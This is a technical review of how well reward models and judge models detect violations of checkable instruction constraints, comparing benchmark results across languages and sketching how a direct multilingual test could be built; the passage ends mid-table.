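Skywork's 0.133 is not directly comparable with Gemini 3 Pro's 0.609 or the human score of 0.755 because the scores come from two different tasks. Gemini 3 Pro and the human annotators had a checklist. Nobody has measured how well people rank these answers without one.

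The results for whole answers allow a fairer comparison. Gemini 3 Flash reaches a correlation of 0.513 and GPT-5 mini 0.456, both only about 0.06 lower than with a checklist. No dedicated reward model, scalar or generative, reaches an average of 0.2. If ties are ignored, a correlation of 0.513 corresponds to ranking about 76% of pairs correctly, and 0.133 to about 57%. By this estimate, the best reward model ranks the worse answer first in more than 40% of pairs.

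The test makes scalar reward models look somewhat worse at detecting violations than they are. Judge models receive a prompt that tells them to put instruction following first, while scalar reward models receive only the conversation and the answer, with no indication that compliance is the only criterion. Developers use scalar reward models the same way in training, though, so the low score still matters in practice.

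The other feature is a group of 50 instructions in which the user contradicts the system prompt. In one, the system prompt requires three bullet points, four sections and some words in capitals, and the user then asks for five bullet points, two sections and no capitals. The benchmark treats the system prompt as binding. Gemini 3 Flash correctly listed every difference between the two answers, then chose the one that followed the user's request. On these 50 instructions, Skywork's correlation is −0.489, far worse than guessing. This reflects a difference over which instructions take priority rather than a failure to check the constraints.

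The reward models would still do poorly without such cases. Even on ordinary single-turn instructions, Skywork's correlation is only 0.153. Skywork beats GLM-4.6 by 13 points on RewardBench 2 but only matches the much weaker Qwen 3 32B on IF-RewardBench. Apparently, a reward model can do fairly well when an answer either meets or breaks one added constraint and still struggle to rank answers that meet four or five constraints out of six.

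### Which constraints are harder to judge

Wen and colleagues sorted the constraints into seven categories and compared the judge models' verdicts with the labels in each. The judge models did best on numerical and format constraints, such as writing a poem of 15 lines or answering in JSON. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on style and on situation, which covers instructions to play a role or answer within an imagined scenario.

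The comparison covers only judge models with a checklist. For them, the result seems encouraging, since most checkable constraints concern numbers and formats. Scalar reward models get no checklist, and the RewardBench 2 results show that they often fail even when a program could check the answer. The benchmark's numerical examples concern lines, words and solutions, and counting a single letter or spotting one accent could well be harder.

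A program can't always check numerical constraints either. If the instruction is to write ten titles of at most eight words each, the program first has to work out which parts of the answer are titles. Wen and colleagues mention this as one reason for using human labels.

Judging became harder when an instruction contained more constraints and when a stronger model had written the answers. Stronger models leave fewer and less obvious violations, so a grader may become inadequate as the policy it grades improves. Reasoning helps somewhat. When Wen and colleagues switched off GLM-4.6's reasoning, its correlation in constraint assessment fell from 0.422 to 0.284. Taking the majority verdict of seven runs raised the correlation to 0.484.

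### From benchmark scores to best-of-N sampling

If these benchmarks are useful, reward models that do well on them should also select better answers. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models. A fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including IFEval, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. They chose a weak policy because stronger ones often got most of the 16 answers right, so the choice of answer made little difference. Across the reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average result of this best-of-N sampling.

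The correlation was lower for IFEval alone. Malik and colleagues note that IFEval results also correlate less with results on the other tests, so following checkable constraints may be a somewhat separate skill. Whatever the reason, a developer who picks a reward model by its overall score can be less confident in it for constraints than for mathematics or code.

Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 300 new instructions from a chat platform. A language model wrote eight answers to each, 15 graders selected the best one, and annotators determined what share of the constraints it met.

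With whole-answer judging, the answers GPT-5 mini selected met 85.7% of the constraints, and those Gemini 3 Flash selected met 85.4%. Skywork's reward model scored 81.7% and InternLM2-20B-Reward 79.8%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose rankings on IF-RewardBench have a correlation of exactly zero, scored 79.6%, which is probably close to what random selection would score. If so, best-of-8 sampling added about six percentage points with the best judge model, two with Skywork and almost none with InternLM2.

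Scores on IF-RewardBench predicted these results better than scores on RewardBench 2 and two other benchmarks did. The comparison somewhat favored IF-RewardBench, because the same research group used the same annotation procedure for the benchmark and the best-of-8 experiment. Its instructions are also more like those 300 instructions than prompts with one added constraint are.

### A high score is not enough for reinforcement learning

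Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy, again Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 over nine tests before training.

Nine reward models came from the same model lineage as the policy and were trained on preference data that covered the PPO prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.7%, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a slightly better policy (60.2) than the highest-scoring (59.8). Only very poor reward models made the policy noticeably worse. One that scored 6.1%, far below chance, lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

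The reward models with the highest benchmark scores in this experiment did badly in PPO. Three of them, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored between 69.4% and 72.9% on RewardBench 2 and gave the best results in best-of-N sampling, but in PPO they raised the policy's score only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, but different developers trained them further in different ways, which was apparently enough to make the reward models a poor match for the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

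These averages combine knowledge, reasoning, code and other skills, so they don't show how well the policies follow constraints. A policy could average 60 whether or not its reward model had penalised forbidden letters.

### Chinese and English in one score

IF-RewardBench uses both Chinese and English sources, but Wen and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two languages, and they leave language-specific constraints to future work. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 0.513 could therefore reflect similar performance in both languages or much better performance in one.

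## Do reward models grade less accurately in languages other than English?

On average, reward models grade less accurately in other languages than in English, but the gap depends heavily on the model and the language. Researchers have mostly measured this gap on general answer quality, so their results provide little direct evidence about checkable constraints.

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test in *M-REWARDBENCH*. They started with RewardBench, the English predecessor of RewardBench 2. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated these into 23 languages with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and removed items that didn't translate well. (Their results list only 22 languages, apparently because the two Chinese scripts share a column.) This left 2,869 pairs per language, divided into chat, harder chat, safety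 and reasoning. A reward model that guessed would pick the better answer 50% of the time.

Some of the removed items depended on English letters, words or grammar. One was a request for a new language whose words mix letters and digits, another for two rhymes for "moon", and a third for corrections to the grammar of an English restaurant review. Dropping these from a translated test makes sense, but they were also the items closest to a constraint on letters or accents. A reward model can therefore do well on the Spanish part of M-RewardBench even if it can't detect whether a response contains an ñ.

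### Judge models lose less than reward models

Gureja and colleagues published results for 23 graders. Judge models scored about 3 points lower on average in other languages than in English, and none lost more than about 6. Scalar and implicit reward models lost more than 8 points on average, and the worst lost more than 13. Implicit reward models are language models trained directly on preference pairs, and their score for an answer depends on the probability they assign to it.

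The table shows how far seven of the ten best graders fell in each part, in percentage points.

| Grader | Type | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | judge model | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | judge model | −2.8 | −6.0 | −4.2 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | judge model | −1.8 | −11.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | judge model | −1.8 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −1.5 |
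| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | reward model | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | implicit reward model | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

Accuracy fell least on reasoning, probably because numbers and code stay the same in translation. The difference between judge models and the other graders is largest in ordinary chat. Model size may explain part of this difference, since the reward models in the table are much smaller than most of the judge models.

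Some reward models also score much lower in some languages than in others, which the averages don't show. URM got 79.8% in Spanish, 75.2% in Japanese and 64.0% in Hebrew. Another reward model, Tülu 2.5 13B, got 75.2% in Portuguese but 56.3% in Hindi, not far above guessing. GPT-4 Turbo's scores varied less, from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. Across all 23 graders, the average was about 70% in French, Spanish and Portuguese, 67% in Japanese and 64% in Persian.

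In a separate part of the benchmark, graders choose the better of two translations between English and either German or Chinese. GPT-4o chose correctly in 93% of pairs when humans had rated one translation the best of five and the other the worst, and in 72% when both came from the middle of the range. An answer that meets a constraint and one that violates it may differ by a single letter, so the harder pairs are probably the better guide to how well graders would check constraints.

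### A 2026 rerun

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) reran the chat and safety parts with four reward models. The table compares each model's accuracy in English with its average over the 22 other languages and its worst result.

| Reward model | Chat: English | Chat: other languages | Chat: lowest | Safety: English | Safety: other languages | Safety: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
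| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 85% | 56% (Hebrew) | 90% | 84% | 75% (Hebrew) |
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | 98% | 97% | 90% (Chinese) | 92% | 85% | 80% (Greek, Hindi, Persian) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 81% | 70% (Japanese) | 93% | 85% | 77% (Ukrainian) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 99% | 90% | 74% (Hebrew) | 93% | 87% | 79% (Arabic) |

All four models were less accurate outside English in both parts. URM scored only 56% in Hebrew, which is hard to reconcile with Zhou, Resck and colleagues' description of the accuracies as uniformly high. That score is unlikely to be due to chance, because Hebrew was also URM's weakest language in the original test. Smaller differences are weaker evidence, because each figure appears to come from only 100 pairs, which gives an accuracy of 90% a sampling error of about six points either way.

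Four judge models were also tested, but their accuracies are less informative because a tie counted as correct. The models gave each answer a whole number from 1 to 5, so one that gave every answer a 3 would have scored 100%.

The reward models in this rerun date from 2024, so the gap may have changed for newer ones.

### How much of the gap comes from translation?

A grader may prefer the wrong answer because it handles Hindi badly or because the translation spoiled the better answer. To estimate the effect of translation, Gureja and colleagues repeated part of the test with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker translation system than Google Translate. Graders scored one to three points higher on Google's translations than on NLLB's, so poor translation lowers measured accuracy. Gureja and colleagues didn't compare Google's translations with human ones, so translation could still account for some of the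 remaining gap with English.

They also asked native speakers to choose between the answers in a sample of pairs. In Spanish, the speakers agreed with the original English labels in 80% of cases at first and 98% after the researchers filtered and refined the data. Between the two measurements, the researchers also discussed the disagreements with the annotators and updated labels, so the 98% isn't an independent check.

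One way around the problem is to build a test in the language itself, as *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) did for Chinese. The team collected 1,146 prompts from existing Chinese datasets and 1,346 from real users, and had several language models write five answers to each. Annotators compared the answers three at a time, and an algorithm combined their choices into a ranking, treating answers as tied where the choices contradicted each other.

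Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best existing reward model on this benchmark, chose the better answer in 75.4% of comparisons for the dataset prompts and 74.8% for the user prompts. It scored 93.8% on the English RewardBench, but the two tests use different prompts and answers, so the difference of 18 to 19 points doesn't measure the effect of language.

Scores within one language also depend on the choice of test items. Another Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, got 91% on RewardBench chat pairs translated into Chinese and 85% on translated safety pairs in the 2026 rerun, but only 72.1% and 70.1% on the two parts of CheemsBench, which is also in Chinese. The RewardBench pairs are probably easier, which would also explain the model's 99% on English chat. A high score on translated pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can separate answers of similar quality.

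Training on Chinese preference data improved accuracy a lot. A reward model that Wen, Lou and colleagues trained on their own data scored 85.7% and 83.2%, and still got 91.9% on the English RewardBench. Some of this improvement may come from the model learning the annotators' standards, since people following the same procedure labelled part of the training data and the whole benchmark. On the user prompts, existing graders did comparatively well on "complex instructions", but that category doesn't separate out the constraints that a program could check.

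### Three faults that look alike

These accuracy figures all measure how well a grader ranks answers within one language. A grader's scores can also differ between languages in two other ways. A constant shift gives every answer in a language the same bonus or penalty, and a narrower spread puts the scores in a language closer together.

The table shows invented scores for four English answers and for their translations under each fault. Answer A is the best and D is the worst.

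| | English | Constant shift | Narrower spread | Wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer B | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Answer C | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Answer D | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest minus lowest | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Order | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Accepted with a cut-off of 1.5 | A | A, B, C | none | B |

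A constant shift preserves the order of the scores and the gaps between them, so best-of-N sampling would still choose A, provided all the answers are in the same language. The shift matters with a fixed cut-off, because C now passes. A narrower spread also preserves the order, but it halves every gap and can push good answers below the cut-off. A wrong ranking can leave the average and the spread the same as in English, so a researcher who compared only those two figures would miss it.

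If A complies with a constraint and B is the matching answer that violates it, a scalar reward model misses the violation only in the last column. By contrast, a judge model that gives each answer a verdict may accept more violations in some language if it becomes more lenient there, even though it would still rank each pair correctly.

### Higher scores in languages with less data

Zhou, Resck and colleagues looked for such shifts by scoring translations of the same answers one at a time. They used the worse answer from each RewardBench pair so fewer scores would cluster at the top of the scale. Four judge models rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the four reward models scored them in the usual way.

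Lower-resource languages tended to get higher scores. The judge models' average scores ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25. The reward models gave their highest average scores in Greek and their lowest in English. Their scores were generally higher in languages with less web text, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Exceptions included Indonesian, where scores were almost as low as in English.

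One safety item asks why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer accepts that premise. Skywork's Llama-based reward model scored this answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although it ranked the better answer first in both languages. When the researchers set a single cut-off at the median score across all languages, 23% of the English safety answers passed under this model, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

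All three faults appear in the reward models' scores:

- **Constant shift:** With a single cut-off, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates averaged 33.4 percentage points. Subtracting each language's average score reduced it to 11.6.
- **Narrower spread:** After this correction, the standard deviation of the scores was 5.92 in English and only 4.69 in Persian, about a fifth less.
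- **Differences between individual answers:** About 81% of the remaining variation was common to all languages, because some answers simply scored higher than others. The other 19% depended on the combination of answer and language.

The 19% includes the effect of the narrower spread, so it isn't an error rate for rankings. Also, an uneven effect of language reverses the ranking of two answers only if it exceeds the original gap between their scores. Pairwise accuracy measures those reversals directly.

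Language alone explained between 0.7% and 16.5% of the variation in a reward model's scores, depending on the model and the part of the benchmark. Most of the variation comes from the answers themselves, but even a modest shift in scores between languages can move many answers across a cut-off near the middle.

Gureja and colleagues produced the translations with Google Translate and then had people check the results. Zhou, Resck and colleagues, however, say that professional human translators produced them, and treat them as identical in meaning. Differences in translation quality may therefore account for some of the shift.

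Two newer judge models, GPT-4.1 mini and a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages ranged from 0.55 to 1.28 points. The paper calls these frontier models, but both are now well behind the strongest models.

The researchers suspect that less familiar languages get higher scores because reward models give higher scores when they are uncertain. To test this, they measured how improbable each answer was under the language model underlying each reward model. On average, languages with less probable text got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.81 across the pooled results. But when the correlation was calculated separately for each combination of reward model and benchmark part, it averaged only 0.38. Within a single language, less probable chat answers often got lower scores. Uncertainty may therefore contribute to the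 higher scores, but it doesn't fully explain them.

A lenient judge model might accept more violations of checkable constraints in Hindi than in English. This is an inference from these results, since the judge models rated overall quality, not compliance with particular constraints.

### Do judge models agree with themselves across languages?

A judge model can also be equally strict on average in two languages but accept different answers in each. Fu and Liu (2025) tested this in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* with five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. The tasks were question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue, in 25 languages altogether. Each model saw the same reference answer in several languages and either judged whether it was correct or graded it from 1 to 5.

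They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters. Here each language counts as a rater. If P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate one would expect by chance, then

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means that the verdict never depends on the language, and 0 means that verdicts agree across languages no more often than they would by chance. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the individual results they publish average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

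Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can be as low as 0.3 even when verdicts rarely differ. On question answering, Aya accepted 96.9% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.30. If it had accepted answers at random at that rate, its verdicts in any two languages would have agreed about 94% of the time. The kappa implies that they agreed about 96% of the time, which is high but only slightly better than chance. Llama's verdicts on translation are more worrying. It accepted just 53.6% of the answers, and its kappa of 0.15 implies that its verdicts in two languages agreed only about 58% of the time.

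Agreement with English was generally higher for European languages than for lower-resource ones. Neither size nor multilingual training guaranteed better consistency. Qwen's 14-billion-parameter version was more consistent than its 72-billion-parameter version on translation, and Aya, which was trained for many languages, was no more consistent overall than Qwen. These results cover only five models, all from 2024 or earlier, so size and multilingual training may still help in some cases, but developers can't assume that they will.

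Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on question answering from 0.25 to 0.32. Fu and Liu also tried a majority vote of Llama, Qwen and Aya. It usually beat the least consistent of the three, but Qwen alone was more consistent than the vote on yes/no verdicts for question answering and mathematics.

Every answer was a correct reference answer, so each "incorrect" verdict was a false rejection. The experiment did not measure how often these judge models accept wrong answers, so it can't provide a false-acceptance rate for violated constraints.

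### How often researchers check their judge models

These problems would matter less if researchers tested each judge model in the language where they use it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed how often they do, searching the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers on language processing, up to November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned judge models, only 33 both focused on multilingual or lower-resource settings and used a language model to evaluate outputs.

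Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge model with human ratings or other reference labels in at least one language, two checked only its consistency, and eight didn't check it at all. The 23 include some papers that validated the judge model in one language and used it in others. One group built a judge model for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English.

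The papers also relied on a narrow set of models. Twenty-six used a GPT model as a judge, and ten used no other kind. If GPT models share a weakness in, say, Yoruba, a second GPT model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

The review recommends checking judge models against human judgments in every language where researchers use them, and preferring other metrics that work at least as well. A correctly written program does at least as well at checking a ban on katakana or accents. Dussolle and colleagues used programs for M-IFEval, partly because judge models tend to favour their own answers. The review excluded M-IFEval from its 33 papers because that benchmark uses programs instead of judge models.

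## Has anyone measured missed violations language by language?

No published study seems to have given reward models pairs of answers that differ only in whether they meet a checkable constraint, then reported the violations they missed in each language. Researchers have built most of what such a study needs, but for other purposes.

The versions of IFEval in other languages come with checkers, but they measure how well policies follow instructions, not whether a grader detects violations. Dussolle and colleagues tested eight policies with theirs, and Zeng and colleagues tested more than 20. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a Russian version. Human translators rewrote its prompts, and the developers adapted the letter counts to Cyrillic.

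In MAXIFE, the judge model handles only instructions that no program can check. Liu and colleagues compared it with human raters on those instructions alone, so their results don't show how often it would miss a violation that a program finds. *VerIF* (2025) compares programs with judge models on the same answers and finds programs more accurate on constraints such as keywords and length, but it breaks down the results by type of constraint rather than by language.

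### Why the gap exists

Most multilingual benchmarks use the same items in every language so that the scores are comparable. This design excludes constraints such as a ban on katakana, which has no Hindi equivalent. Gureja and colleagues removed items that depend on English letters, words or grammar. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) started from IFEval's constraints and kept only those that a program could check in all six of its languages. IF-RewardBench tests graders on constraints, but Wen and colleagues divide their main results by type of instruction, not by language.

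Benchmarks can include constraints that apply in only one language. *MM-IFEval-Pro*, which tests models that handle images as well as text, labels every constraint as bilingual, English-only or Chinese-only, so it can keep rules about capitals in English and about punctuation in Chinese without treating them as the same task.

### What agreement with people leaves open

*XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the multilingual test that comes closest to measuring a judge model's errors on individual constraints. It has 465 instructions, each with one to five added constraints, in English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. It excludes constraints such as capital letters, alliteration and word counts because they depend on the language.

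GPT-4o judged the answers by replying yes or no to a list of questions, such as whether each section has at most two sentences. The questions were in English even when the answer was in Swahili, and GPT-4o also received the English version of the instruction. Two people reviewed its verdicts on 360 answers from three policies. They agreed with GPT-4o on 92.3% of the questions in Swahili, 93.0% in Arabic and between 95.1% and 96.8% in the other four languages.

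These figures don't show how many violations GPT-4o missed, because that also depends on how many violations there were. In the full test, by GPT-4o's count, the three policies met an average of 90.1% of the requirements in English and 52.0% in Swahili. If the 360 answers are similar to those in the full test, one can calculate the worst case, in which every disagreement was a violation that GPT-4o accepted.

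| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Violations reported by GPT-4o | 9.9% | 48.0% |
| Disagreements with people | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Violations in the worst case | 14.1% | 55.7% |
| Highest possible false-acceptance rate | 30% | 14% |

The lowest possible rate is zero in both languages, so GPT-4o may have missed a larger share of violations in English than in Swahili, even though people agreed with it more often in English.

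A newer benchmark, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), covers other languages but no checkable constraints. It contains human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including Urdu and Yoruba. The criteria are relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best of 12 judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the annotators 68.8% of the time on average. Always giving the most common verdict would have scored 66.0%.

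### Stray foreign words in MM-Eval

The closest evidence on reward models comes from *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 4,981 pairs in 18 languages. The pairs are divided into reasoning, chat, safety, linguistics and "language hallucination", which means switching into another language. A sixth part covers 122 languages.

To build the 1,203 language hallucination pairs, GPT-4o wrote answers in seven languages, and the researchers corrected or discarded them. GPT-4o then made a spoiled copy of each remaining answer by inserting words from other languages, and the researchers confirmed that the foreign words were there. A test of missed violations needs pairs like these, in which the two answers are similar apart from the violation. The table shows how often four of the five reward models preferred the spoiled copy.

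| Reward model | Spanish | Catalan | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 7.3% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 9.1% | 10.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 16.1% | 17.5% | 21.1% | 10.2% | 16.6% | 19.3% | 13.9% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 23.7% | 33.5% | 17.2% | 21.9% | 30.4% | 22.9% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | 22.4% | 28.9% | 29.4% | 25.8% | 15.5% | 37.0% | 45.8% |

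The ranking of languages varies by model. Basque, which has the least data of the seven, was the worst language for FsfairX and Tülu, but Skywork did better in Basque than in Spanish. Most columns contain between 166 and 194 pairs, so a rate of 20% has a sampling error of about six points either way. Tülu's gap between Korean and Basque is far too large to be chance, but most of Skywork's differences could be. The test has no English pairs, so it can't show whether any of these rates is higher than in English.

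Judge models varied even more. Self-Taught Evaluator, an open judge model built on Llama 3.1 70B, chose correctly in 97.6% of the pairs. GPT-4o was correct in 69.2%, although it had inserted the foreign words itself.

A stray foreign word resembles a violated script rule because a few words spoil an otherwise good answer. In Korean, Arabic or Bengali, a program could even find many of these words by their script. But the prompts don't ban foreign words. A reward model can still penalise them as poor writing because mixed languages make an answer read badly. Katakana is normal in a Japanese answer, and only the instruction makes it a mistake. Reward models could well miss more violations of a katakana ban than they missed foreign words here, although an explicit ban might also help them notice violations.

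The linguistics part tests knowledge of letters and sounds more directly. Its questions cover alphabetical order, rhymes and homophones, with 75 pairs in each of six languages. Skywork chose the right answer in 85.3% of pairs in English, 77.3% in Spanish, 73.3% in Galician and 65.3% in German. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.0% in English to 68.0% in German. German has plenty of training data, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the lower scores, and the German items may be harder. Each pair contains a right and a wrong answer to a short question, so the results don't show whether a grader would notice one wrong letter in a long text.

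### Scores that drift to the middle

The part with 122 languages tests whether graders separate good answers from bad ones equally clearly in every language. Each prompt requests an example of a reading test. The good answer is a real test, with a passage, a question and a set of choices. The bad answer combines pieces of different tests, so the question is unrelated to the passage. Every language has the same 50 items.

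For each language i, Son and colleagues subtract the average score of the bad answers from that of the good ones. They call this gap ΔSᵢ, divide it by the largest gap in any language, and average the results over all N languages:

LCI = (1/N) × Σ (ΔSᵢ / ΔS_max).

The result is the Language Consistency Index, which divides a grader's gap in each language by its largest gap and averages the ratios. A grader with gaps of 4, 3 and 2 points in three languages gets (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75, and one with equal gaps everywhere gets 1. OpenAI's models scored near or above 0.8, while open judge models and reward models generally did not score above 0.6.

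In languages with less data, good answers got lower scores and bad answers got higher ones, so the gap between them shrank. This may partly explain why Zhou, Resck and colleagues found higher scores in such languages, since they scored only the worse answer of each pair.

Some judge models apparently couldn't read the answers at all, so they could check a constraint only by luck. Prometheus 2 8x7B, an open judge model, gave an English reading test about early humans 5 out of 5. It gave the same test in Malayalam a 1 and criticized a question on battery life that the test didn't contain. In Amharic, it gave a nonsensical test a 5 and praised the passage as if it were about libraries, when it was about courier companies.

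For reward models, the drift matters only if it changes the order of two answers. Suppose compliant answers score 1 point higher than their violating twins on average, and the difference is normally distributed across pairs with a standard deviation of 1. The violating twin then scores higher in 16% of pairs, so the miss rate is 16%. If the average difference falls to 0.5 and the standard deviation stays the same, the miss rate rises to 31%. If the standard deviation also halves, the miss rate stays at 16%. The index uses only averages, so it has the same value in both cases.

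MM-Eval's overall scores do seem to be some guide to how useful a reward model is. Son and colleagues used five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to multilingual competition maths problems. The models' MM-Eval scores predicted how well they did this (R² = 0.85), while their RewardBench and M-RewardBench scores predicted it hardly at all. This is weak evidence because it covers only five models and one subject, and judging maths answers is very different from checking a constraint such as the number of accents.

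All these graders date from 2024 or earlier. Later work still uses the benchmark, but not always the 122-language part, where the drift appeared. *mR3* (2025), which presents multilingual reward models that reason before they score, leaves that part out.

### Why the known figures can't be combined

One might estimate a reward model's rate of missed violations in another language from its miss rate in English and its general loss of accuracy in that language. Suppose the model misses 20% of violations in English, and its accuracy on general answer quality is 90% in English and 82% in Hindi. Adding the lost 8 points to the English miss rate gives 28% for Hindi. The general error rate rose from 10% to 18%, so multiplying the English miss rate by 1.8 instead gives 36%.

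Neither calculation is justified, because the model's lower accuracy in Hindi may have little to do with constraints. If it has trouble with the meaning of Hindi sentences, it might still detect a forbidden punctuation mark, and the miss rate would stay near 20%. If it can't match an instruction about a letter to that letter in the text, it might miss close to half of the violations and still judge general quality well.

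Some constraints have no English figure for missed violations to use as a baseline. English has no katakana, for example, and a model's ability to spot the letter u is a poor guide to whether it can tell ñ from n.

### A test that would answer the question

A direct test needs pairs of answers in each language that differ only in the violation. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with several constraints, is a partial template. It asked language models for one answer that satisfies a constraint and one that breaks it, then scored four judge models separately on each kind, which gives both a false-acceptance and a false-rejection rate. But a model asked to break a ban on accents may put them everywhere, while real violations are often just two or three accents that the policy left in. A better test would start with a compliant answer and have an editor add one violation to some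 copies and several to others.

Both answers should also come from the same source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, gave GPT-4o human-written texts in 30 languages, each paired with a version machine-translated into another language and back. GPT-4o showed little preference for the translated version in languages with plenty of data, but a much stronger preference in languages with little. If native speakers wrote the compliant answers and a translation system produced the violating ones, some apparent misses would actually come from this preference.

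Even a perfect edit can change how natural an answer reads. Under a ban on katakana, a compliant answer about the djembe might spell "rhythm" in hiragana, as りずむ, but most Japanese readers would find the usual katakana リズム more natural. Researchers can measure this effect by scoring every pair of answers with and without the ban in the prompt. If a reward model scores the katakana version higher in 80% of pairs without the ban and 30% with it, the miss rate is 30%, but the ban clearly affects the scores. If the figure is 80% in both cases, the ban has no effect on which version the model favors.

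Checkers should supply the labels, because human standards vary too much between languages. In PRIMEAPE, annotators rated two answers equally natural in 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French ones. That difference probably reflects the annotators more than the answers. Native speakers are still needed for narrower questions, such as whether the checker is right and whether the edit changed anything else.

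Each language should have two sets of constraints. Some, such as a fixed number of bullet points, apply in every language and show the effect of the language itself. Others, such as bans on katakana or accents, apply only to certain languages and should be reported separately. Judge models should also get each question in both English and the language of the answer, since Li and colleagues tested only English questions.

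### How many pairs it would take

Suppose the true miss rate is 20% in English and 30% in Spanish. By the usual approximation for comparing two proportions, each language needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pairs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. With these rates,

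n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290.

The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. About 80 pairs per language are enough to tell 20% from 40%, but telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,090. A study that compares ten languages with English is also more likely to find a difference by chance. Correcting for this by dividing the 5% significance threshold by ten raises the requirement from 290 pairs per language to about 490.

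The pairs must also be independent. Ten edits of one answer, or ten reward models scoring the same pair, don't count as ten pairs. M-IFEval has only four prompts that require a certain number of ñs, so researchers would have to write many more. Estimating the miss rate for each constraint separately also requires a larger sample. If the 290 Spanish pairs cover five constraints equally, each has 58 pairs, and a miss rate of 20% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

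Much of the material already exists for the constraints that work in every language. Jayakumar and colleagues have about 800 human-verified prompts in each of 14 South Asian languages. Wen and colleagues kept 71.2% of their pairs after review, and at that rate a team would have to prepare about 410 pairs to end up with 290. Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour, and each pair took 12 minutes, including written reasons for five separate judgments. Even at that pace, one reviewer paid the same rate could go through 410 pairs in 82 hours, for about $2,050 per language.

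## Why would a grader miss a forbidden letter or a missing accent?

Nobody has tested the causes directly. Three explanations are plausible: language models process tokens instead of letters, preference data outside English is scarce, and the people who label that data rarely have a reason to base a preference on a letter rule. Several experiments are relevant to these explanations, though most tested ordinary language models rather than graders.

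### Tokens instead of letters

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. The tokeniser starts with the bytes that store the text and joins them into longer pieces that are in its vocabulary. The vocabulary consists mostly of sequences that were frequent in a large sample of text, so common English words usually have their own token. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text online, a plain English letter takes up one byte, ñ two and an Amharic character three.

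The table shows two extreme ways a tokeniser could split the Spanish word "años" (years) and the Amharic word ሰላም (peace). Each two-digit code stands for one byte.

| Word | Characters | Bytes | If the vocabulary contains the whole word | If it contains only English text and single bytes |
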